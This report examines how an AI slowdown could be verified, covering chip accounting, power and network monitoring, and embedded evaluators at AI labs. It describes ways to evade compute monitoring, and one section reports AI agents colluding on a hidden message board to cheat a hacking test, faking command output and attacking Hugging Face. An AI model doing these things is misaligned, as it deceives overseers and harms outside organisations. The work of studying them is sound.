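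Another way to find undeclared data centres is to look for the spending in financial records. American banks already report suspicious transactions to the government, and *AML for AI as a verification mechanism* proposes adapting these anti-money-laundering checks to detect preparations for large training runs. At 2025 prices, 10,000 H100s cost around $300 million, not counting the building and the power supply. A private company would find it hard to spend that much without leaving a trace, although shell companies can obscure the buyer's identity. The method is much weaker against states, whose cheating matters most, because they could pay from a secret budget.

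### Counting the chips

Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking the chips first and the buildings second. They calculate that a site with 5,000 H100s needs only about 6 MW, too little power to identify it reliably, while most data centres contain no AI chips. The chips come from a few factories and can be traced through orders, shipments and payments.

Chip accounting uses this trail to calculate how many chips a country should have. Over a given period:

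unexplained remainder = opening stock + chips made + chips imported − chips exported − chips scrapped − declared closing stock

A large positive remainder means that chips are missing or that one of the other numbers is wrong. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) describes the case of Megaspeed, a cloud provider in Singapore that had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors by November 2025. Nvidia catalogued equipment equivalent to about 86,000 processors at Megaspeed's sites, which left a remainder of about 50,000, more than a third of the total. Most of these were newer models, so together they were equivalent to about 111,000 H100s. The balance doesn't show where the chips went, and Epoch AI allowed for the possibility that none of them had gone to China.

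The same method is harder to apply to the whole world. Public sources link 15.7 million of about 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. Many of the other 4.5 million belong to smaller companies that investigators could probably identify, but perhaps a million chips would still have no known owner. Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't establish where it is, and Epoch AI's catalogue of large data centres covers only about 15% of the chips.

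Customs data should show chips crossing a border, and a sudden rise in imports beyond what a country's declared data centres need would be a warning sign. Smugglers get around this by lying about the goods or the final buyer. The US State Department's Blue Lantern programme already checks buyers of American arms before and after shipment, and Wasil and colleagues suggest similar checks for AI hardware.

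Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's AI compute. The 90% confidence interval runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Allegations in indictments and press reports account for nearly 300,000, and the rest depends on how much smuggling investigators miss. The range is wide because Epoch AI assumes that they detect somewhere between 10% and 80% of it.

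It also shows how rough a first balance for China would be. The compute China bought legally or made itself was equivalent to about 1.2 million H100s. If its government declared only that compute, the remainder would be at least 290,000 H100s on these figures, enough for 29 clusters of 10,000 chips.

Most of these chips probably don't belong to a secret state project. Selling them is legal in China, and many are presumably doing ordinary commercial work, so the Chinese government could find and declare a large share. The owners would be more willing to come forward if the United States promised not to punish them or their suppliers. Without that promise, an honest government might submit an incomplete declaration because its own companies were hiding chips from it.

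Older chips cause a similar difficulty. Companies bought millions of them before anyone kept a register, and some have since resold, moved or thrown away theirs. An owner can also report a working chip as scrapped. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments buy broken chips and certify their destruction, so that they could count scrapped chips themselves instead of relying on owners' reports.

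China's own chip production affects the balance more each year. IFP estimates that Huawei will make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips in 2026, against 6.89 million for the United States, according to the Hudson Institute. A B300 is equivalent to roughly two and a half H100s, so Huawei's output would be about 155,000 to 400,000 H100-equivalents. This is a small fraction of American production, but the gap between the low and high estimates would fill about 24 clusters of 10,000 H100-equivalents each. Outsiders can estimate how many wafers a factory processes more easily than how many working chips it gets from each wafer. If half the chips on a wafer work instead of 40%, output is a quarter higher.

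In September, Huawei brought forward its schedule for new AI chips while admitting that supply couldn't keep up (Peddie, 2026, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*). Deng (2026), in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market*, expects Huawei and Cambricon to dominate China's AI server market as Nvidia retreats. If so, Nvidia's sales records and foreign customs data will cover a falling share of China's new chips, and only Chinese factories will have figures for the rest.

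### People who might talk

A secret project needs engineers, builders, electricians and suppliers, and any of them might report it. Baker and colleagues counted 287 contributors listed by OpenAI for GPT-4, 529 by Meta for Llama 3 and 1,254 by Google for Gemini. The lists probably omit most of the people who built and maintained the data centres.

Numbers like these can make a secret hard to keep even if each person is very likely to stay silent. If each of n people independently has a probability q of reporting the project in a year, the chance of at least one report is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. With 300 people and a q of 0.5%, that chance is 78%, above the 50% needed to deter cheating in the earlier prisoner's dilemma. With 50 people and the same q, it is 22%.

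The assumption of independence is generous. A government can choose loyal people, watch them closely and threaten their families, which lowers q for everybody at once. It can also divide the work so that few of them understand what they are building. As AI takes over more of the engineering, n falls. Baker and colleagues expect that some people will still be needed, including managers and construction workers, but a violation that once needed hundreds of researchers might need only dozens.

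An agreement can try to raise q by rewarding people who report violations. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, for example, can pay people who report financial wrongdoing 10 to 30% of the resulting penalties. Three of them shared $83 million after Merrill Lynch, a bank, paid $415 million to settle a case over its misuse of customers' money. A reward is less likely to persuade someone who can't safely contact the people offering it, so Wasil and colleagues also suggest regular in-person meetings between employees and the checking authority.

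Whistleblowers can expose sites too small for satellites to spot easily. Twenty small sites are harder to see than one large one, but they usually need more people, any of whom could report them. A report could also reveal forbidden research that uses hardly any chips. It may be mistaken or malicious, however, so somebody has to confirm it before the other side acts.

### New chips, old chips and a shrinking target

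Supporters of chip tracking argue that the supply chain is too concentrated for a large hidden project to get chips without being noticed. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines, and three firms make nearly all the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced processors. Koopmanschap and Barten think building a secret factory for frontier chips is infeasible today and will probably remain so for some years.

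If the parties track every new chip from the factory to a monitored site, a hidden stock can't grow, and inspectors mainly have to search for chips that already existed when the agreement began. In Scher and colleagues' timetable for that search, authorities would register clusters of more than 10,000 chips on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. On their assumptions, the smallest clusters in each group would need slightly longer than the deadline to complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP. Larger ones could finish before they were registered. A cluster just under 10,000 chips would need little more than a day, but authorities might not register it until day 10. Meeting the deadlines also depends on owners cooperating or searchers finding the clusters.

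The argument is much weaker for chips that companies have already bought, and it weakens for new ones as China builds its own chip industry. China's factories would be too large to hide, but China could understate their output unless inspectors had access to them.

Better algorithms make a hidden stock of chips more dangerous even if it never grows. A cluster of 10,000 chips that now needs nine and a half months for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP could, after two years of threefold annual gains in algorithmic efficiency, produce an equally capable model in about a month. The secret project couldn't easily replace worn-out chips, and it would have to discover the better methods itself or copy them. Copying would be simple if the declared labs kept publishing their methods.

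A large secret project would be hard to hide at first, especially if it needed 100,000 chips or more. That may be enough to verify a slowdown of a few years that still allows large training runs. It isn't enough to verify a ban on training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, because a cluster that could break the ban in a month would be too small for satellites to find reliably. The longer an agreement lasts, the more its safety depends on slowing research into better algorithms, and informants are likely to be more useful than satellites for detecting that research.

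## Monitoring what declared chips are doing

Once checkers know where a party's chips are, they still have to find out whether the party is using them as it declared. Ten thousand chips in a declared building might be serving customers, running permitted safety research or training a forbidden model, and the building looks the same in all three cases.

One way to find out what declared chips are doing is tactical monitoring, which means continuously observing particular things such as a training run, a queue of jobs or a cluster of chips. Treaty law has no settled term for this, and researchers more often write about "compute verification" or "workload classification". The main attraction of monitoring is speed, because it could raise an alarm during a forbidden run that an audit might uncover only months later.

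### Job records and chip counters

Large clusters use scheduling software that records which job ran on which chips, when and for whom. Checkers can use these records for what Scher and Thiergart call compute accounting, which resembles the balance for missing chips. The operator of a site with 10,000 chips has to account for 240,000 chip-hours a day. If checkers can confirm 95% of them, the remaining 12,000 are equivalent to 500 chips running all day. At the training speed assumed earlier, 500 chips would need about two months to reach 10²⁴ FLOP but 16 years to reach 10²⁶, so a mild limit is much easier to check than a strict one, as with hidden clusters.

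Job records are available today, but they can reveal customers and research plans, and the operator could falsify them. The chips' built-in counters reveal less. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) tests a classifier trained on nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, including power, temperature and memory use. The researchers collected these readings once a second during 1,404 runs on nine types of chip. The classifier distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy, without access to code, data or model weights. Accuracy fell to between 43% and 87% on the most difficult workloads when the researchers disguised them in ways that were new to the classifier. It also wrongly flagged about 3% of the runs that weren't training, which would mean about 30 false alarms a day at a site running 1,000 such jobs a day.

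But the operator's own software reads these counters. It could replay readings from a permitted job while the chips did something else, as Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) point out in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*. The method can work against a determined state only if the chips protect their readings from their owner, and nobody makes such chips yet.

### Power sensors

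Checkers can avoid this problem by bringing their own sensor. Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a current probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 chip. In each training step, the model processes some data, then works backwards to calculate how its parameters should change, and then updates them. Inference, which is running a finished model, has only the first phase. The update is especially easy to recognise because the chip's power draw briefly dips. A classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy from five-second recordings, even for models not in its training data.

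The researchers then tried four ways of disguising training as inference, which slowed the training by 28% to 69%. The most successful method mixed small updates into ordinary inference and reduced the detection rate to between 48% and 88%. Adding a rule to detect the dip brought the rate back up to at least 98%.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, built a detector from recordings of an operator's declared work. It flags anything else, so nobody has to foresee every way of disguising undeclared work. In tests on one H200, it flagged at least 99.9% of five-second windows of undeclared training and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. At that rate, 10,000 chips would produce about 27,000 false alarms a day, although a rate based on a single alarm is very uncertain.

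An alarm from this detector means only that the chip did something undeclared. The detector may also miss training if an operator secretly trains a model while the reference recordings are being made, because the recordings would then include training as normal activity. Inspectors would therefore have to supervise the recordings and regularly test the detector with known training runs.

A large site would need thousands of these probes. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) examined whether a single meter on the site's power supply could be enough. In a big training run, thousands of chips repeatedly calculate together and then exchange their results, so the site's power use rises and falls regularly, about once a second. Inference has no such pattern because the mix of requests keeps changing. In simulations, a meter that took two readings a second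 detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs within five minutes, with false alarms in 1% of five-minute windows.

The best disguise hid training in 73% of these windows. Even so, the meter detected 87% of such runs within a day, and in a small experiment the disguise nearly doubled the computation needed to train a model. The results are encouraging, but the power data came from a mathematical model of a data centre. The meter would also react to any other load with a similar rhythm in its power use.

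Power readings are much worse at showing how much computation took place. The energy needed for one operation depends on the number format, the data and the chip's voltage, so the same amount of energy can power very different amounts of computation. Kimpson and colleagues measured this on Nvidia's older A100 chips in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026). In the worst case, even a perfect meter could not rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the machine's capacity. The figure can exceed 100% because hidden work may use a faster number format than the declared work.

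If checkers could also re-run the declared work and restrict how the operator used the chips, the figure fell to as little as 5.9%. On 10,000 H100s, 5.9% would still be about 1.5 × 10²⁴ operations a month.

### Network taps and slow links

A network tap copies the traffic on a cable. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a design for a tap on every cable between a data centre and the outside world. For each group of data packets, the tap calculates a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anybody alters the data but doesn't reveal its contents. The checkers receive only the hashes, and the operator stores the data. Later, the checkers choose some hashes at random, and the operator must produce the matching data inside a sealed facility.

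The number of records the checkers need to challenge doesn't depend on the total traffic. If a fraction p of the records is false, checkers who challenge k records at random will find at least one false record with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. With 3,200 challenges, the chance is 96% if one record in a thousand is false. If only one in ten thousand is false, the chance is 27%, but it rises to 96% if the checkers repeat the 3,200 challenges every day for ten days.

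The tap makes it hard to get a secretly trained model out of the building unnoticed, though it doesn't prevent the training itself. For this to work, guards and inspections have to make sure there is no other cable or radio link. The design also has to remove messages that an operator could hide in the timing or addressing of packets. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a demonstration device would cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

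Slow links would restrict what chips can do together. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data centre into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones out of it. If a group generates 100,000 tokens a second and each token takes up 200 bytes with its packaging, the group needs a link of 20 megabytes a second. To train a model jointly with other groups, it would have to exchange an update for every parameter. For a trillion parameters at two bytes each, exchanging two terabytes over this link would take 28 hours, whereas a normal training step takes seconds.

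Labs could reduce the gap by compressing the updates or exchanging them less often. A group of 128 chips could also train alone, and would need only about three weeks to reach 10²³ FLOP, the post-training limit in the draft treaty from *If Anyone Builds It*. Still, this method protects secrets well, because inspectors need to see the wiring but no code or data. Scher and Thiergart think it would need only minor changes to existing technology.

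### Re-running samples

A matching hash proves that the operator hasn't changed a record since the tap captured it. Checkers can test whether the declared model produced that record by giving the same model the same input on another machine and comparing the results.

The results often differ even if everyone is honest, because computers round numbers and the rounding depends on the order of the calculations, which varies with how busy the server is. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter et al., 2025) cites a test in which one model gave 80 different answers to the same prompt in 1,000 attempts, although the software was set to choose the most likely token every time. The paper's own method reuses the original run's random seed and checks each token in the recorded text, and more than 98% of tokens then match. Within 300 tokens, the method can detect that an operator ran a cheaper, less precise version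 of the declared model. Exact repetition is also getting easier because common serving programs such as vLLM and SGLang have adopted techniques for it, according to *LLM-42* (2026).

Re-running training takes more compute. Checkers could choose two saved versions of the model and repeat the training steps between them. For a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, repeating 1% takes 10,000 chips about three days, so the checkers would need a large cluster of their own or would have to repeat a much smaller share of the run.

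The machine that repeats the work also needs the model's weights, which are among a lab's most valuable secrets. In principle, a zero-knowledge proof could show that a calculation was correct without revealing the weights. But on figures that Karvonen and colleagues cite, proving a single 2,000-token answer from a fairly small model would take about six weeks. So for now, re-running would have to happen in a sealed room at the host's site, with only the verdict coming out.

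### Location, software and memory

A chip can help to prove where it is by answering signed messages from servers in known places. Signals travel at most 300 km in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within 1,500 km of the server. This gives only a rough location. Anyone who extracted the chip's secret key could also have another device answer in its place, and Scher and Thiergart expect that chips would need better protection against this.

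Workload attestation extends the idea to software by having the chip sign a statement identifying the code it is running. Nvidia already sells confidential computing, which isolates a job from the rest of the machine and supports such statements. In *Confidential AI Solutions*, Nvidia advertises it for all 72 AI chips in a Vera Rubin rack. Frontier training uses many racks, so *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* proposes covering an entire data centre and adding tamper-evident cameras. Nvidia's customers may accept its signature, but the Chinese government would have little reason to trust an American company's chips to report on American labs.

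A secret training run also has to store its half-finished model. Checkers can disrupt this by making the operator overwrite a machine's memory and prove it. In a method described in *Memory Wipes*, by the engineering company Amodo, the checkers send a random starting number, from which the machine calculates enough values to fill its memory, each depending on earlier ones. They then ask for the values at random positions and allow about a millisecond for each answer. That is too short to recalculate a value, so the machine must have stored them all, leaving no room for anything else.

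Based on tests on H200s, Amodo estimates that this would take 43 minutes for one tray of Nvidia's newer GB200 system. Wiping its disks too could take more than 24 hours. Less than a gigabyte should remain unwiped, far too little to hide a two-terabyte model.

### A day at an inference-only data centre

A hypothetical data centre has 10,000 chips, and its owner has declared that it only serves customers. At midnight the owner submits hashes of the two models it will run and a list of the racks that will run them. In the morning demand picks up, and power use rises without a repeating pattern. The taps send hashes to the checkers continuously.

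At 11 o'clock, a meter on one of the halls shows power use rising and falling at regular intervals. The checkers treat this as the IAEA treats an anomaly, as a reason to ask questions rather than proof of a violation. The owner explains that the servers are summarizing a million documents for a customer in equal batches. This is plausible because large batch jobs can produce power readings similar to those from training.

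The checkers choose several hundred hashes from that hour. The owner delivers the data for those hashes to the sealed room, where a machine repeats the work and produces the same tokens. The checkers close the case by mid-afternoon without reading any documents.

If the hall had been training a model, the owner could not have shown enough genuine customer work to account for the chips' time. The owner would also have had to send the finished model out through a tapped cable, as two terabytes of data that no customer had requested.

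In the evening the owner installs a new version of one model, and the checkers compare its hash with the declaration. At night, when demand is low, the checkers pick a rack at random for a memory wipe. The owner has to disconnect the rack first and wipe all its trays together, since data could otherwise move from one tray to another. At midnight the checkers add up the 240,000 chip-hours and look at what remains unexplained.

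Researchers are testing parts of this system. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, Amodo describes a pilot that combines network taps with Karvonen and colleagues' method on a rack of H200s. Another company, Lucid Computing, runs racks of H100 servers where a government-funded team tries to defeat the monitoring and publishes its findings, including failures. The announcement gives no results from either project.

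### Why reinforcement learning blurs the line

Reinforcement learning includes a lot of inference, because the model has to write its attempts at each task before it can be trained on them. Writing a token takes about two operations per parameter, compared with six for training on it. But chips process existing text three to five times faster than they write new text. If they process it four times faster, writing a token takes as long as eight training operations per parameter, so the chips spend 57% of their time writing. If the lab discards half the attempts before training, this share rises to 73%.

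On a single cluster, a power sensor may still detect the updates. The disguise that worked best against Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier was small updates scattered through a lot of inference, which gives a rough idea of how difficult detection could be. A lab can also generate the attempts in one data centre and update the model in another. The first site then runs only inference, so a power sensor there would detect no training.

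Checkers would have to follow the data instead. A site that generates attempts at problems for training needs frequent model updates and sends its output to a training cluster, while a site that serves customers may keep the same version for weeks. The samples that checkers re-run might also contain thousands of attempts at the same problem, although permitted safety tests can look like that too. An agreement would therefore do better to define an inference-only site by who receives its output, and to require taps on the links between a lab's own sites.

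### Equipment that both sides can trust

The host worries that a foreign sensor will record more than the parties agreed. Researchers have used physical signals from chips to work out the design of the models running on them, so a fast power probe could be used to spy. Negotiators could compromise on a much slower probe, since Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier performed almost as well with 256 times fewer readings. The checkers worry that the host will tamper with the sensor so that it always reports normal activity.

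Taking a device apart may not settle either question. Cankaya notes in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* that researchers have sabotaged a chip by changing only the chemical treatment of its silicon, a change that is nearly impossible to detect even with an electron microscope. He adds that nuclear arms control experts spent three decades trying to build electronics both sides could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple devices.

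One remedy is joint development. From 2007, British and Norwegian scientists worked together to design a detector for inspecting nuclear warheads. It showed only a green or red light, to protect secrets about the weapon. Joint design makes it harder to include a hidden function, but it doesn't prove that the factory followed the design.

Random selection helps each side check that the other has not rigged the sensors. Suppose the checkers supply 20 identical-looking sensors, and the host picks ten at random to dismantle before installing the rest. The host has a 76% chance of picking at least one rigged sensor if there are two, and a 50% chance if there is only one. In either case, the host must be able to recognise the sabotage. The checkers can use the same procedure if the host supplies the sensors.

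Cankaya would avoid shared chips. In his design, a splitter made of fused glass fibres sends identical data to two computers, one built by each side. Both computers run the same check, and a result leaves the room only if they agree. The host also receives a copy of everything that goes to the checkers. The two sides then need to trust only simple optical parts, which either side can examine under a microscope.

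### How soon monitoring could start

Most of the methods that Scher and Thiergart surveyed in 2024 still needed years of research. Baker and colleagues similarly expected in 2025 that states could get around monitoring that relies on chips, taps and sensors until researchers made substantial progress. In *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, AI Frontiers argues that governments could begin a slowdown now by placing inspectors inside the labs, without waiting for tools that can resist a state.

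Scher and Thiergart agree in part, since they think physical access can often replace missing technology. This is clearly true for location, because an inspector can count the chips and install a camera instead of relying on a location signal. But an inspector can't tell what a chip is calculating by looking at it, and would have to see job records and code, which contain much of what the host wants to protect. The disagreement is therefore largely about how many secrets governments and companies would give up to start early. Sensors and taps also require physical access, because somebody has to install and guard them.

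Power sensors look more promising after the 2026 tests than they did in 2024, when Scher and Thiergart thought it would probably be difficult to identify training from power use if a determined state tried to hide it. But the strongest results come from single chips and simulations, and Kimpson didn't test an operator who adapts to the detector. Job records and site meters could probably be in use within months of an agreement, as long as nobody relied on them alone. Cankaya wants his system to take weeks or months to install and to cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, but it is still a draft design. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* recommends building an incomplete system early, with the legal powers to close its gaps quickly once governments want to.

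## Auditors and embedded evaluators inside AI companies

Power meters and network taps can show that a cluster is training a model, but not whether the researchers who ordered the run wanted to make AI safer or more capable. To learn that, someone has to read project plans, look at code and talk to staff. Amodei considers this kind of access the key to verifying any promise to slow down, and Anthropic has begun to provide it.

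Outsiders can play three different roles inside a company:

| Role | What they see | How long they stay | What they can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor | Records and systems covered by a stated standard | Weeks at a time | Report whether the company meets the standard |
| Embedded evaluator | Much of what an employee sees | Continuously | Report what they find |
| Supervisor | Whatever the law entitles them to see | Continuously or in regular visits | Order changes and punish refusal |

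The nonprofit METR has worked at Anthropic as an auditor and more recently as an embedded evaluator. It has no power to order changes there.

### What bank examiners caught and missed

Amodei uses banking as a precedent. American regulators keep examiners at the largest banks year-round. They read internal risk reports and question managers, and the bank can't lawfully refuse to show them its books. When examiners find a weakness, they can require the bank to fix it, and their agency can fine the bank or restrict its business if it doesn't.

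Close supervision seems to make banks somewhat safer. In 2020, the economists Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser compared the largest banks in each Federal Reserve district, which get more attention from supervisors, with similar banks elsewhere. The closely watched banks made less risky loans and had steadier earnings, but were no less profitable and grew just as fast.

Bank examiners have also missed problems or failed to get them corrected. In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost at least $6.2 billion on credit derivatives, although dozens of examiners worked at the bank. The bank had left the trades out of some of its reports to them, and they didn't ask for the missing data. A Senate investigation found that examiners at Washington Mutual, which failed in 2008, had recorded more than 500 serious deficiencies in five years, but that their agency did little to make the bank correct them. The agency was funded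 by fees from the firms it supervised, and Washington Mutual paid 12 to 15% of those fees.

An embedded evaluator could fail as the JPMorgan examiners did, by not seeing the part of the company that matters. The failure at Washington Mutual would be hard to avoid, because an evaluator can't make the company fix anything. But evaluators can publish their findings, which bank examiners must generally keep secret. Silicon Valley Bank had 31 open supervisory warnings when it collapsed in 2023, and its depositors didn't know about them. In a slowdown, publication may matter more than the power to give orders, because a rival mainly needs to know whether the other side is keeping its word.

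### The plan and who has adopted it

Under Amodei's plan of September 2026, evaluators would have offices, access badges and company laptops, as ABC News reported. They would check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess whether its models pursue the goals their developers intended. Amodei wants them to examine the training process as well as the finished models.

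Six days after the essay, Anthropic announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, will test models and their safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for this work. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that no standards exist yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and that nobody has settled how to pay for them.

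On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had started giving a team from METR employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) put the team at six people. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio, another evaluator, and was in early talks with several more organisations, including Hugging Face.

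Anthropic's terms for METR are fairly generous. According to *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Sizov, 2026), the METR team can use roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to the team as they would to colleagues. Anthropic can't veto publication, but it can demand redactions in predefined categories, such as customer data, legally privileged material and information about model architectures. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

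Other companies have promised less or given fewer details. Altman called embedded evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would follow, according to ABC News. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement of 29 September, is looser. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* describes four layers of oversight, including internal and external audits. Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia joined the White House meeting.

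According to Anthropic, the Accord's signatories pledged to work with independent external "auditors or evaluators". Because of the "or", a company could presumably keep the promise by hiring an auditor for a few weeks each year, without embedding anybody. Open Magazine reported that the White House was considering whether to make the Accord binding.

### What outside reviewers have found

After its models attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI let two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, work at its offices for a total of six days, according to beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The company gave them about 1,300 transcripts, including the models' raw reasoning, and arranged for them to talk with staff.

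*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents in separate test environments used an unsanctioned message board to help each other cheat on a hacking test. They developed a general method of cheating within four hours, then spent days trying to make the results look legitimate. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, most often to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. Before these findings came out, the public had heard of only one or two agents attacking Hugging Face, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). Agents also faked the output of a command in more than 7% of the transcripts, although the fakes were crude trials that a reader could easily notice.

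The model behind most of the attack was an internal prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, so evaluators who tested only public models could not have examined it. That is a good reason to put outsiders inside the company. But OpenAI set the limits of the inquiry, and the investigators had no mandate to judge its safeguards, the extent of the breach or its plans to prevent another one. Nearly all their data came from 7 to 13 July, although OpenAI has said that agents had used such message boards since May and that the compromise of its own systems continued after 13 July. A reviewer checking a slowdown on similar terms could describe one week's training runs accurately without knowing anything about the next week's.

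Preparing for an outside review can itself reveal problems. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, Anthropic noticed a set that its own search for security incidents had missed, including a fourth case in which a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to another organisation's systems during a test. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company then widened its search from about 141,000 transcripts to 481 million and found no other case as serious.

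METR has also reviewed Anthropic's risk reports, in which the company assesses how likely its models are to cause a catastrophe. In May, METR (2026) found that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. For example, Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but partly because of evidence that appeared after the model's release.

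The October review covered a different danger, that a misaligned model might do serious harm when people rely on it for important work. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal version of its August report. They had none of the access that Anthropic announced that month. The company could have vetoed publication, but it redacted nothing.

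The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic had concluded. They attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and much less to safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Even a fairly light review therefore left them less reassured than they would have been with only the public version.

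The review most relevant to a slowdown is METR's study of how fast Anthropic is improving its models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and studied data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. They estimated that progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as it had been from March 2024 to October 2025, but said that 1.3 or 3 times wouldn't surprise them. They guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

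Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone who looked only at public models could still see a single jump in capability with no lasting change in pace. That reading no longer fits once internal data on unreleased models is included.

### How much of a slowdown they could verify

Embedded evaluators are well suited to checking that Anthropic waits 14 days before using a new model in capabilities research. During the wait, they could look at which teams had used the model and for what. An auditor who came once a year would have to reconstruct this from old records.

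A wider search for forbidden research would take much longer. Suppose a lab has 1,000 internal projects, ten of which break the agreement, and evaluators examine 200 at random. They have about an 89% chance of picking at least one of the ten. If only two projects break the agreement, the chance is 36%. If each project took one evaluator a week, six evaluators would need about 33 weeks to examine 200, which is too slow if a secret advantage can become decisive in a few months. They could speed this up with AI tools or by starting with the projects that use the most compute.

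The calculation also depends on a complete list of projects. A lab that wanted to cheat would leave the forbidden ones off, as JPMorgan left trades out of its reports. After reviewing an earlier Anthropic report, METR admitted that it had taken many of the company's claims on trust, and that its methods would not have withstood a developer trying to game the review. Employee-like access helps because evaluators can hear about unlisted projects from colleagues, and because internal systems are harder to falsify than a document written for outsiders. Evaluators could also search the data centres' job records for chip-hours that no listed project explains.

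Comparing companies is harder still. METR's main measure was Anthropic's own version of a capabilities index that Epoch AI maintains. On this index, Anthropic's models since October 2025 had improved 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks. If an agreement capped acceleration at 1.5 times the earlier rate, whether anyone had broken it could depend on which calculation was used.

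The companies also write many of the standards themselves. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's July models had crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. But Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for such automation among the changes since the previous report. A company may have good reason to revise a threshold as it learns more, but a slowdown agreement could not let any party do so alone.

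Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, argues that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access, according to EconoTimes. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* is a start, because it assesses whole companies and METR designed it to be repeated regularly. Having one team use one method at every lab would make the results easier to compare. It would also give a small group of people an unusual amount of secret knowledge about competing firms, and any blind spot in the method would affect every lab's results.

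### Independence and the right to report

The blogger SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges considers the social ties the most serious problem. METR refuses cash from the labs but accepts free use of their models, which has monetary value. Gyges also traces $10 million of METR's funding through a RAND programme to Coefficient Giving, a foundation whose main donors have invested in Anthropic. Anthropic can also dismiss METR at will, though Gyges considers this perhaps the least serious objection.

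Gyges wrote this in September, and some later events weaken the case. METR published conclusions that were surely unwelcome to Anthropic, and the October terms removed the veto. Gyges also accuses Amodei of a "malicious lie" in comparing METR with a bank regulator, but Amodei mentioned the precedent in half a sentence and didn't claim that METR would have a regulator's powers. The objection about dismissal is stronger than Gyges allows. An evaluator who expects to lose access after one hostile report has a reason to write a milder one, even if nobody threatens them. A law could remove that reason by requiring labs to keep evaluators and barring labs from dismissing a team over its findings. Amodei included embedded evaluators in the legislation he proposed in November.

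An auditor with the right to publish its conclusions may also be unable to publish the evidence for them. Under the terms of its study of Anthropic's acceleration, METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so to protect confidential information that could help other developers move faster. That reason is sensible, and would be even more so during a slowdown, but readers have to take METR's word for the conclusions. Mowshowitz would like Congress to subpoena the full report, which would at least let a body with legal powers see the evidence.

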